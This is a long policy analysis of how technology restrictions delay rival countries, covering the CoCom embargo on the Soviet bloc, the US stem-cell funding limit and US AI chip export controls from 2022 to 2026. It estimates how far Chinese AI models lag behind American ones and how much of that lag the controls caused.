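The United States also restricted research more directly in August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study newer lines with private money, and other countries could set their own funding rules. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to measure how much new American research built on earlier discoveries in the field, compared with research abroad. American output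 fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, largely through researchers at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners. The limit clearly slowed American research for a few years, but because the study compares American output with foreign output, it cannot show how long the limit delayed any particular discovery worldwide.

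## Why some restrictions held for longer than others

The United States acted largely alone when it limited encryption exports and tightened its drug law. During the Cold War it also took part in a much wider restriction, a Western embargo on advanced technology for the Soviet Union and its allies. The embargo lasted 45 years, and the countries behind it made most of the world's advanced computers and chips. The Soviet record is therefore a good test of whether cooperation among suppliers makes a restriction more effective.

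### How CoCom worked

Governments ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they founded in 1949 and dissolved in 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and, from 1989, Australia, which was the seventeenth to join. Officials met in Paris to agree on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. CoCom was never based on a treaty. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that it remained a "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

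Decisions applied to every member at the same time, so a French company could not legally take a sale that an American one had to refuse. A government that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. Exceptions grew to thousands a year in the 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union improved.

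The United States went further than its partners. It was the only member that controlled reexports, according to *The Cold War History of Export Controls* (Galeev and Sastry). In 1976 a Defense Department task force argued that knowing how to design and manufacture a product mattered more than the product itself. American officials then extended their controls to manufacturing know-how and pressed the other members to do the same.

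### How far the Soviet Union lagged

*Soviet Computer Technology* (CIA, 1985) has the best dates for when equivalent American and Soviet civilian products first reached customers. The Soviet Union was three to five years behind in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and minicomputers, seven to eight in mainframes (large general-purpose computers) and about ten in high-performance magnetic disks. An American company delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985.

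The dates of first deliveries understate how far the Soviet Union lagged in use. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet factories made between a hundredth and a thousandth as many. When the agency counted quantity and quality, it put the Soviet Union several more years behind. This may be why it estimated in 1986 that the Soviet semiconductor industry as a whole was eight to nine years behind. Western experts generally put Soviet information technology five to ten years behind or more, according to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*.

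The CIA believed that high-priority military projects had enough computers despite the shortage, while ordinary factories and the Soviet Union's allies had to wait.

### How much of the lag the embargo caused

Soviet computing started close to the frontier. Soviet engineers had a working stored-program computer in 1951, two years after the first British one, even though CoCom already existed. Soviet computing later fell behind, and Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, blames much of this on Soviet choices. Soviet engineers favored analog computers, which represent numbers as voltages and suit engineering calculations, while American companies found an enormous market for digital machines that kept business records. The Soviet military's main computer did not get transistors until late 1964, after American manufacturers had stopped making computers with vacuum tubes.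 Goodman thinks the military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them.

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies began copying IBM's System/360, a family of mainframes that could all run the same programs. The embargo could not keep the software from them, because IBM had thousands of customers around the world and several Soviet-bloc countries had legally bought IBM machines. The copies, called Ryad, still took as long to develop as the originals had.

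In one case, the Soviet Union got nearly everything that an embargo would normally withhold. It bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, a radiation-resistant type that the United States used in missiles, along with documents detailed enough to build more factories. The Japanese handed over the plant in December 1976. In its first 18 months, it produced fewer than 8 million bits of memory, less than 5 percent of its rated capacity. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. This is only one factory, but it shows that buying a plant could achieve little without good suppliers.

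In its 1985 report, the CIA gave nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computers, and export controls were not among them. The reasons included quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, secrecy between institutes, and officials' fear that computers would weaken their control of information.

Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, also put most of the blame on the planned economy, noting that the gap did not close after the United States eased its controls in 1969. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because CoCom continued to restrict sensitive technology through the 1970s and the gap in chips may have narrowed. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s, though the department wanted strict controls and so had a reason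 to emphasize the damage from leaks.

Some evidence suggests that the embargo slowed Soviet industry. An undated CIA report states that CoCom and American controls had so far denied the Soviet Union the technology to mass-produce integrated circuits. The 1985 report forecast that Western factories or detailed production know-how would narrow particular gaps, at least temporarily.

East Germany's spying also suggests that a planned economy could benefit from foreign technology. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. This estimate doesn't convert into years of delay, and the spies collected information from many industries, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that denying technology had no effect.

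A reasonable rough estimate of the target delay that the embargo caused in microprocessors is zero to five years, and the plated-wire factory suggests that the true figure was in the lower part of that range. Most Soviet microprocessors resembled American ones and arrived about four to six years later. The CIA thought that engineers with a sample in hand needed one to four years to work out how to copy it. Subtracting leaves zero to five years for everything else, including choosing a chip, obtaining a sample and equipping a factory. The embargo could have lengthened some of those steps, and restrictions on tools might also have slowed the copying. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years.

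The embargo probably mattered more for products that the Soviet Union could have bought but could not make. Without it, a Soviet laboratory might have had a Cray supercomputer soon after 1976, instead of waiting at least nine years for a Soviet-made one. This assumes that Soviet leaders would have bought the machine and that its maker would have maintained it.

### Growing lists, leaks and quarrels

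Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but they call its results mixed and devote much of their article to poor enforcement. The West kept its lead for four decades. Philip Hanson, who wrote a detailed study of Soviet technology imports, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on the Soviet military.

Lind and Mastanduno, who cite Hanson, are more skeptical. They point out that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival throughout, and that the embargo became harder to maintain over time. They think it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members limited it to goods of clear military importance.

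The export control lists grew partly because it was hard to separate the civilian economy from the military one. After Soviet troops rode into Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks from a factory with Western equipment, American politicians wanted to control ordinary industrial machinery too. Presidents Carter and Reagan also used export controls to punish Soviet behavior, such as the trial of a dissident. Officials who feared criticism from Congress had little reason to remove anything from the lists. In the 1980s the Defense Department still wanted to restrict personal computers that were sold in shops.

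Soviet agencies worked hard to get around the embargo. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were working abroad to steal technology. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

The best-known leak came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machines for cutting quieter submarine propellers. Norwegian paperwork listed Kongsberg's goods as spare parts for a civilian plant. Toshiba had refused earlier requests, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. Poor enforcement by one member weakened the joint controls by giving companies in other countries a reason to cheat.

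Members also disagreed over how far American law applied abroad. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that also applied to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfill their contracts.

The evidence fits a leaky embargo that added a few years to a Soviet computing lag with mainly domestic causes. The embargo could still slow the Soviet Union when it leaked, because stealing a machine takes longer than ordering one, and the thief gets no training or repairs. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding one another. The embargo probably made this waste worse by keeping computers scarce. But the West's lasting lead doesn't prove that the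 embargo worked, since the Soviet economy would have held its computer industry back anyway.

### Comparing the four restrictions

The table compares the CoCom embargo with the American restrictions on encryption, supercomputers and drugs. For CoCom, "restricting country" means all the members as a group.

| Thing restricted | Outside suppliers | Ease of copying | Restricting country's market share | Main way force was lost | Target delay | Home delay | Frontier delay |
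|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of strong encryption, to 2000 | Many, with 805 products from 35 countries in 1999 | Very easy | Most everyday software | Free copying and foreign products | About zero for algorithms; 1–5 years for everyday use | 1–5 years for everyday use | About zero for algorithms; 1–5 years for everyday use |
| Exports of supercomputers and their chips | Five companies in three countries in 1998 | Hard until clusters improved | Large, with Japan the main rival | Faster ordinary computers, and clusters | 0–6 years | About zero | About zero; up to 1 year after the 2015 chip denial |
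| Home sales of unapproved drugs, after 1962 | Many, mainly in Europe | Easy for a known drug, hard for a new one | Almost half of world revenue in the early 2010s | Launches abroad, then faster reviews | Not applicable | Up to 9 months on average for drugs also sold in Britain; 3.5–5 years for the total number | 0–2 years for the total number |
| Exports to the Soviet bloc under CoCom, 1949–94 | Few outside the members | Easy for software, hard for chips and disks | Most advanced technology | Theft, smuggling and exceptions | 0–5 years for making chips; perhaps 9 or more for having a supercomputer | About zero | About zero |

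Restrictions delayed their targets longest when they covered physical goods that were hard to make. The CIA thought that even a novice could copy a stolen program immediately, while a team might need years to copy a chip. Ryad is a partial exception, because free software did not help much until Soviet factories could build computers to run it.

Much of the difficulty lay in tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. Export controls can preserve an advantage in such skill, but they don't create it. Lind and Mastanduno cite managers at a Soviet chemical plant who made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify the use of both hands and the number of turns. Chip factories needed far more practice. American manufacturers told the CIA that very large production runs had taught them which steps ruined chips, so low Soviet output was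 itself an obstacle to improving.

Restrictions also tended to delay their targets longer when there were few outside suppliers. Supercomputer buyers had far fewer alternatives than people who wanted encryption programs. This advantage can disappear even if the law doesn't change. By the early 1990s, a National Academies panel found that more manufacturers and cheap, interchangeable computers had made control less feasible.

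The effect of allied participation is harder to judge, because no comparable embargo without allies exists. CoCom closed off the most obvious alternatives, and the Toshiba case shows what happened when members did not. But the Soviet economy was also worse suited to developing computers than most, which would have lengthened the country's lag whether or not the allies took part. American rules that went beyond the joint ones hurt American suppliers even among allies. In 1988 European executives told Goodman's committee that manufacturers had chosen Japanese parts because American reexport rules required so much paperwork, according to *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*.

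None of these features explains the frontier delays. CoCom faced few outside suppliers and restricted goods that were very hard to make, but it caused almost no delay at the frontier because its members continued to develop computers and sell them to one another. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of their total trade, so they lost little by giving some of it up.

A large home market seems more relevant, because it let the drug law and the encryption rules affect products sold everywhere. The 2015 chip denial is an exception, since its target was already at the frontier.

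Four cases cannot establish a rule, because there are more features than cases and the features tend to occur together. For example, a product that requires a lot of tacit skill will usually have few suppliers. The delays also measure different milestones, from owning one supercomputer to most people using encryption. At most, the table suggests that difficulty of copying matters for target delay, and that the restricting country's importance to buyers and developers matters for frontier delay.

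### Technologies that nobody built

In all four cases, somebody developed the technology. A technology that a restriction stopped completely would have no launch date to compare and would probably not appear in the table. This selection problem makes restrictions look weaker than they are.

Matthijs Maas thinks people have delayed or abandoned technologies more often than historians realize, because less is written about unbuilt weapons than about dangerous new ones. He tries to correct for this in *Paths Untaken* (2022) with a long list of cases. States gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that they started or considered. A Soviet committee canceled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. In England, nobody pursued mechanized sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

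The list is biased in the opposite direction from the table because it includes only cases where restraint seemed to succeed. Some of the abandoned projects might never have worked, and Maas acknowledges that the reason for stopping is often hard to establish. Few of the cases involved unilateral legal restrictions, so they show that long delays can happen, but not how often a law in one country causes them. Maas also finds that unilateral restraint was more likely when a technology needed long development with no profitable product along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions absent or weaker for AI.

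AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks more closely at three cases in which restraint seemed to mean giving up large benefits. The first is geoengineering, which could reduce global warming by putting particles in the upper atmosphere. The group estimates that it could provide benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but scientists and activists have prevented most research. The others are nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. No one ran a challenge trial for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines on other evidence.

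Social norms caused much of the restraint in these cases, and they could spread across borders, which national laws could not. Climate scientists around the world largely avoided geoengineering until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. The number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years. Norms about nuclear power varied more between countries, so France built many plants while Italy banned them.

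The nuclear case also shows how limits on use can slow development. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity reduced construction costs by a roughly constant percentage. From about 1970, rules and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Something similar could happen with any technology that improves through use.

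AI Impacts cautions that perhaps nobody could have collected the benefits in its own examples. Replacing coal plants with nuclear ones would give society cleaner air, but a nuclear plant's owner cannot charge for most of that gain. If no company or government expected to profit much, forgoing trillions of dollars in benefits took less restraint than it seems.

### Stopping innovation and stopping its spread

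Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the three cases for AI Impacts, argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing an existing technology from spreading. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which need money, skilled people and a reliable legal system. He thinks that if regulation ruins one of these centers, the work usually doesn't just move to another country. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it because the design already exists and everyone can see that it is useful.

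Heninger's main example is nuclear power. American rules made new plants uneconomic, and he observes that other countries still build designs from before 1970. This is truer of basic reactor types than of particular models, some of which are newer. Many other countries also restricted nuclear power, so the case cannot show what American rules would have done alone.

The table supports part of Heninger's argument. Encryption algorithms spread with almost no delay, despite decades of American effort to restrict them. But not everything was easy to copy, as the Soviet record with chips and disks shows. Export controls also appear to have delayed some of their targets by more than the 1962 drug law delayed the world, whereas the argument would suggest the opposite.

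That comparison is not quite fair to him, because the drug law made innovation more expensive without forbidding it, and European companies already had their own laboratories. The 2001 limit on stem-cell funding did not forbid research either, and American research soon recovered from it. None of these cases involved a country that had nearly all the capable laboratories and ordered them to stop.

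Goodman found that Soviet engineers were re-creating American computer systems more slowly than Americans had built them, and that Soviet leaders seemed to wait for American results before choosing their next project. This suggests that if American companies had stopped work in 1965, the Soviet industry would have been a poor replacement. Companies in Britain, Japan and western Europe were better placed to carry on, so the delay to the global frontier would have depended mostly on them.

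## US controls on AI chips since 2022

The supercomputer controls are the older restrictions most like the American controls on AI chips. Both cover a physical product that very few companies can make, and both deny it to followers while American laboratories keep working. On that precedent, the chip controls should cause some target delay and almost no frontier delay. But AI chips are easier to use remotely. A company in Beijing can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and until November 2026 the American rules dealt mainly with where chips went rather than who used them.

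### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the most advanced chipmaking tools. Nvidia then had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips, according to Chan's testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). The company designed two versions of its chips for China, the A800 and the H800, which did AI calculations about as fast as the originals but complied with the rules by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. A year later the department tightened the rules to cover both, and Nvidia released a much weaker chip, the H20.

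| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips and chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Extended the limit to the A800 and H800 |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
| April 2025 | Required a license for the H20 |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
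| July 2025 | Said it would license the H20 after all |
| December 2025 | Said it would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much faster chip |
| November 2026 | Restricted the rental of advanced chips abroad and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule |

The Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the Trump administration dropped the rule after protests from industry and allies. Since the government never enforced it, it probably caused little delay.

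The H200 decision changed more. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate that recent policy changes could shrink the speed gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. They also find that Nvidia's data center chips doubled their speed on 16-bit numbers, which AI models commonly use, every 1.43 years. At that rate, the 23.6-fold gap equals about six and a half years of chip progress, and the 3.54-fold gap equals a little over two and a half years.

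The two figures show how far one decision can move the limit, but they do not measure any delay to Chinese AI models. A company with slow chips can connect more of them, although this takes more money, electricity and engineering time.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, covers rented computing power. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said it was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use later changes. Separately, it requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials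 feared diversion, unless the buyer is American-owned.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure similar to MTOPS that multiplies a chip's theoretical speed by the length of the numbers it works on. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s.

That is still enough to train a fairly strong model slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, its leading model of November 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 of them running at 40 percent of that speed would finish the training in a little over five months. All of a data center's Chinese customers share the allowance, but several data centers could each rent out that much as long as their operators did not link them into one system.

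Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Models released in 2026 therefore cannot reflect the rule's full effect.

### Taiwanese, Dutch and Japanese cooperation

The chip rules are American law, but they also apply to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's best chips, because TSMC's factories use American technology. Washington therefore did not need a treaty with Taiwan, but it did need TSMC to check its customers. Those checks did not always work, and the AI Futures Project reports that Huawei still depended on TSMC silicon for its best AI chips.

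The controls on chipmaking tools depended more on other countries. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the first Trump administration got the Netherlands to keep them out of China. In 2023 the Dutch government also restricted some of ASML's older machines, and Japan restricted 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. Without these decisions, Chinese factories could have bought from Dutch and Japanese companies much of the equipment that American companies could no longer sell them.

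So the target delay from these controls is partly due to a small group of countries, rather than to US law alone. The group did not include Malaysia or its neighbors, where much of the renting took place.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Some Chinese companies bought chips before the controls took effect. In January 2025, DeepSeek impressed American engineers with R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Early reports put its training budget at $6 million, but the AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion. The project attributes DeepSeek's success to a large purchase of chips just before the controls began.

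A stockpile of chips loses value as newer chips appear. If speeds double every 1.43 years, a leading chip from October 2022 is about a seventh as fast as one from October 2026. Export controls on chips may therefore have little effect at first and more as the stockpile ages, so the first year or two is a poor guide to their long-run effect.

The AI Futures Project believes that smuggling and legal loopholes gave China a substantial number of chips despite the controls. It estimated that China had about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, compared with 75 percent for the United States, and expected the shares to stay about the same through 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which was responsible for catching smugglers, had a budget of about $200 million for all its work. Because smuggling is hidden, any estimate of how many chips were smuggled is rough.

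Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without smuggling them into China, by renting time on them from data centers in Southeast Asia. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. Cornelißen cites a report in *The Information* that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Moonshot's Kimi K3. If that is right, the most capable Chinese model of the summer relied heavily on hardware that the controls were supposed to keep from Chinese companies.

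The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials investigated for supplying computing power from American chips to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* summarizes press reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and that it delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations to the Entity List on November 23, 2026.

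Blacklisting is an administrative decision, not a court's finding of guilt, and it is unclear how much of the earlier renting was illegal. The November rule takes positions on this question that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. For estimating the delay, the legal question matters less than the four years between the first controls and a rule on renting, during which Chinese laboratories could train models.

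Rhodium Group projects that the United States will have about six times as much AI compute as Chinese firms in 2027. The ratio would be 12 if the government stopped smuggling, enforced the limits on renting and withdrew the H200 licenses. These three sources therefore supply roughly half the compute that Chinese firms are projected to have. The H200 sales are legal, so the leaks, smuggling and renting, account for less than half of that compute.

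### How far behind are Chinese models?

Other measures of the gap between US and Chinese models differ widely from Epoch AI's average lag of seven months. Stanford University's AI Index found near parity in March 2026 (Caixin, *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, 2026). In July, British and American government tests found that China's Kimi K3 was far behind US models in its ability to carry out cyberattacks (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Tom's Hardware, covering a report from Mozilla, put China's open-weight models four months behind (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

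The latest estimates of China's lag are mixed. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might trail by up to nine months. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) described a new Chinese model that had matched an American one within 93 days on one index but was well behind on another.

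| Measure | Date | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | Since 2023 | 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7 percent behind |
| Government cyber tests, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 for top American models |
| Mozilla, open-weight models | By September 2026 | 4 months behind |
| Ahmed's estimate | November 2026 | Up to 9 months behind |
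| Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days behind one American model |
| Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models |

Much of the disagreement comes from the units. The Stanford figure compares ratings from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, was about 40 points lower. A 40-point gap on this kind of scale means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The percentage gap between the ratings has no clear meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena had started its ratings 1,000 points lower, the same two models would be about 8 percent apart.

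The Arena gap had also widened slightly by 2026, though the two countries were still near parity. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was only 0.4 percent behind the best American model.

The measured gap between models also depends on the skill tested. People may not notice which of two strong models answers ordinary questions better, so the models' ratings bunch together. The governments' tests included ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete, working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). That takes many correct steps in a row, so a modest weakness at each step can produce a large difference in the final score.

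Estimates of the lag also differ because they use different dates. On Epoch AI's index, the lag grows by one day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it suddenly drops. A reading taken just after a strong Chinese release, like the one for Kimi K3.1 Pro, will therefore make the lag look short. The lag also depends on whether the American model is dated from its announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so this choice can change a lag measured against o3 by almost four months.

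The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model from September 2025, a score of 145, with a confidence interval from 140 to 153. The bottom of that range is below o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025. The top is above GPT-5, which had the best American score when Qwen3-Max came out. Judged by this score alone, Qwen3-Max could have been eight months behind the best American models or slightly ahead of them. An average over several years and many models is much more reliable than any single comparison, which is the main reason to prefer Epoch AI's estimate of seven months.

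### How much of the lag did the controls cause?

Epoch AI's series has no data from before the first controls, but an analyst can estimate how much more compute Chinese companies would have had without the controls and convert that amount into time.

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without the controls. With a fixed budget, a company would therefore have had 1.6 times as much compute in the counterfactual. If Chinese companies' compute grows fivefold a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimates for training frontier models, the time they need to make up a given shortfall is:

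months of delay = 12 × ln(ratio of compute without the controls to compute with them) / ln 5

| Shortfall in compute | Ratio | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Higher costs under the controls | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Closing the leaks and withdrawing the H200 licenses | 2 | 5 |
| Rhodium Group's whole US–China gap in 2027 | 6 | 13 |

The last row is well above the average lag of seven months, so total compute is not the only factor. American compute is split among many rival companies, which also need it to serve their customers. The AI Futures Project put Google's share of the world's advanced AI compute at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. A country with much less compute can stay close to the frontier if it concentrates its compute in fewer projects.

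Chinese companies can also make up for missing compute with better methods or by learning from American models. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate is that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5 came out three months earlier and scored five points higher on the index, but the formula converts a 16-fold difference into about 21 months of growth. The formula therefore probably overstates the delay caused by a compute shortage.

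Another calculation starts from the lag. Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, according to the AI Futures Project. Combined with the 60 percent higher cost, this means American companies added about 6.4 times as much new compute. On the logarithmic scale used above, the higher cost accounts for about a quarter of that gap and the smaller budgets for the rest. If the compute gap caused the whole seven-month lag, the controls caused a little under two months of it.

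This could be too low, because the controls may have caused the smaller budgets. Companies cannot spend money on chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. Chan attributes the shortage of compute to both the controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Export rules could explain some of a difference that large, but probably not most of it.

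A reasonable estimate of the target delay up to mid-2026 is two to seven months. It would be about two months if the controls only raised costs, and about seven if they caused Chinese companies' entire lag. The delay is probably nearer two months, because Chinese companies had much less money to spend and got many chips despite the controls. It could be under two months if scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods sooner.

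tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability in a way that helps to explain why the delay was not longer. Part of it is homegrown, from Chinese chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), espionage and the use of American models in research. The chip controls acted directly on only some of these. A laboratory that was short of chips could still lean on the other sources.

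### Delays reported in November 2026

Signs of a larger delay appeared around the time of the rental rule. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so in that case its successor would arrive in about July 2027 or later, instead of January 2027.

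Whether this is a six-month delay depends on what Moonshot does with the extra time. If the next model is only as good as the one it would have released in January, the company is six months late, and the following model will be 12 months late. In the simple model of frontier delay, Moonshot would be advancing at half its former speed. If it uses the longer interval to make a bigger improvement, the delay is shorter. It can also release smaller updates in between, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

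The 12-month figure for Moonshot is for a complete cutoff, which may never happen, because the new rule still lets Chinese companies rent up to the threshold and the government may grant licenses for more. The target delay also depends on the best Chinese model from any company, so a slower Moonshot would matter less if a rival with more chips in China took its place.

Z.ai, another leading Chinese laboratory, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. A source told The Business Times that the company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week, so it can hardly explain why the model was already late. The same source attributed part of that delay to American companies' defenses against distillation. Meanwhile, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which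 it says performs like models three or four times its size.

Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly before returning to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). An analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed the chip controls for the delays to Chinese models.

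These reports are early, and some are weak evidence. The sources for Moonshot and Z.ai are anonymous, and a company with a late product has a reason to blame government restrictions. Large models are also often late for other reasons. Still, several companies reported trouble in the same month, and the size of Moonshot's expected delay is plausible, since the calculation above suggests that halving Chinese compute would cause a delay of about five months.

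The Business Times reports that Asian data centers were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip was $7.72 an hour at the end of October and fell 7 percent over the following weeks. Fewer Chinese customers would lower the price, but so would a general loss of confidence in AI.

If the government enforces the rental rule and stops most smuggling, the target delay seems likely to grow by up to about six months by late 2027. It could keep growing after that if Chinese laboratories improve more slowly as well as starting from further back. Such enforcement is far from certain because the policy has changed direction often since 2022.

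### Frontier delay from the chip controls

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. The controls did not stop American companies from buying chips, so they did not directly delay any of those models. The delay to the global frontier is about zero, even if the controls set China back by as much as seven months.

This assumes that no Chinese company would have taken the lead without the controls. Taking the lead would have been difficult with a quarter of American spending on chips, although a Chinese laboratory might have been first at particular skills.

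The controls could also have affected American progress indirectly. TSMC can make only a limited number of advanced chips, and those that Nvidia could not sell in China were available to other customers, mostly American, which may have slightly sped up progress at the frontier. Nvidia lost Chinese sales that could have paid for research, but investors valued the company at $4.5 trillion in early 2026, so it was not short of money. American researchers also learn from Chinese papers, which Chan credits with genuine innovations, and Chinese laboratories with fewer chips may publish fewer papers. All of these effects are probably small, and they partly cancel out.

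If a Chinese laboratory reached the frontier, denying it chips could delay the best model in the world, as the US may have delayed the first computer with a 100-petaflops peak when it denied China Intel's processors in 2015.

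## Whether the controls sped up China's own chips and models

By mid-2026, the controls may have delayed Chinese AI models by two to seven months, but that delay might not last. The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips. If good Chinese chips arrive sooner as a result, China could make up some of the lost time. The target delay could even become negative for some later level of AI, meaning China would reach that level sooner than it would have without the controls.

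### The dispute over self-reliance

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known critic of the controls. According to Rhodium Group, he and others think tighter controls would speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Nvidia would gain from looser rules, but people who don't sell chips make similar arguments. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, accepts that the controls gained time but argues that they also led China to develop a separate technology industry, free of Western influence.

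Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted self-reliance long before 2022 and would have pursued it even with plenty of imports. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, note that China's 13th and 14th Five-Year Plans made technological self-reliance a national priority. The 13th plan, for 2016 to 2020, is better evidence because it came before the United States acted against Huawei in 2019, while the 14th could partly have been a response to that action.

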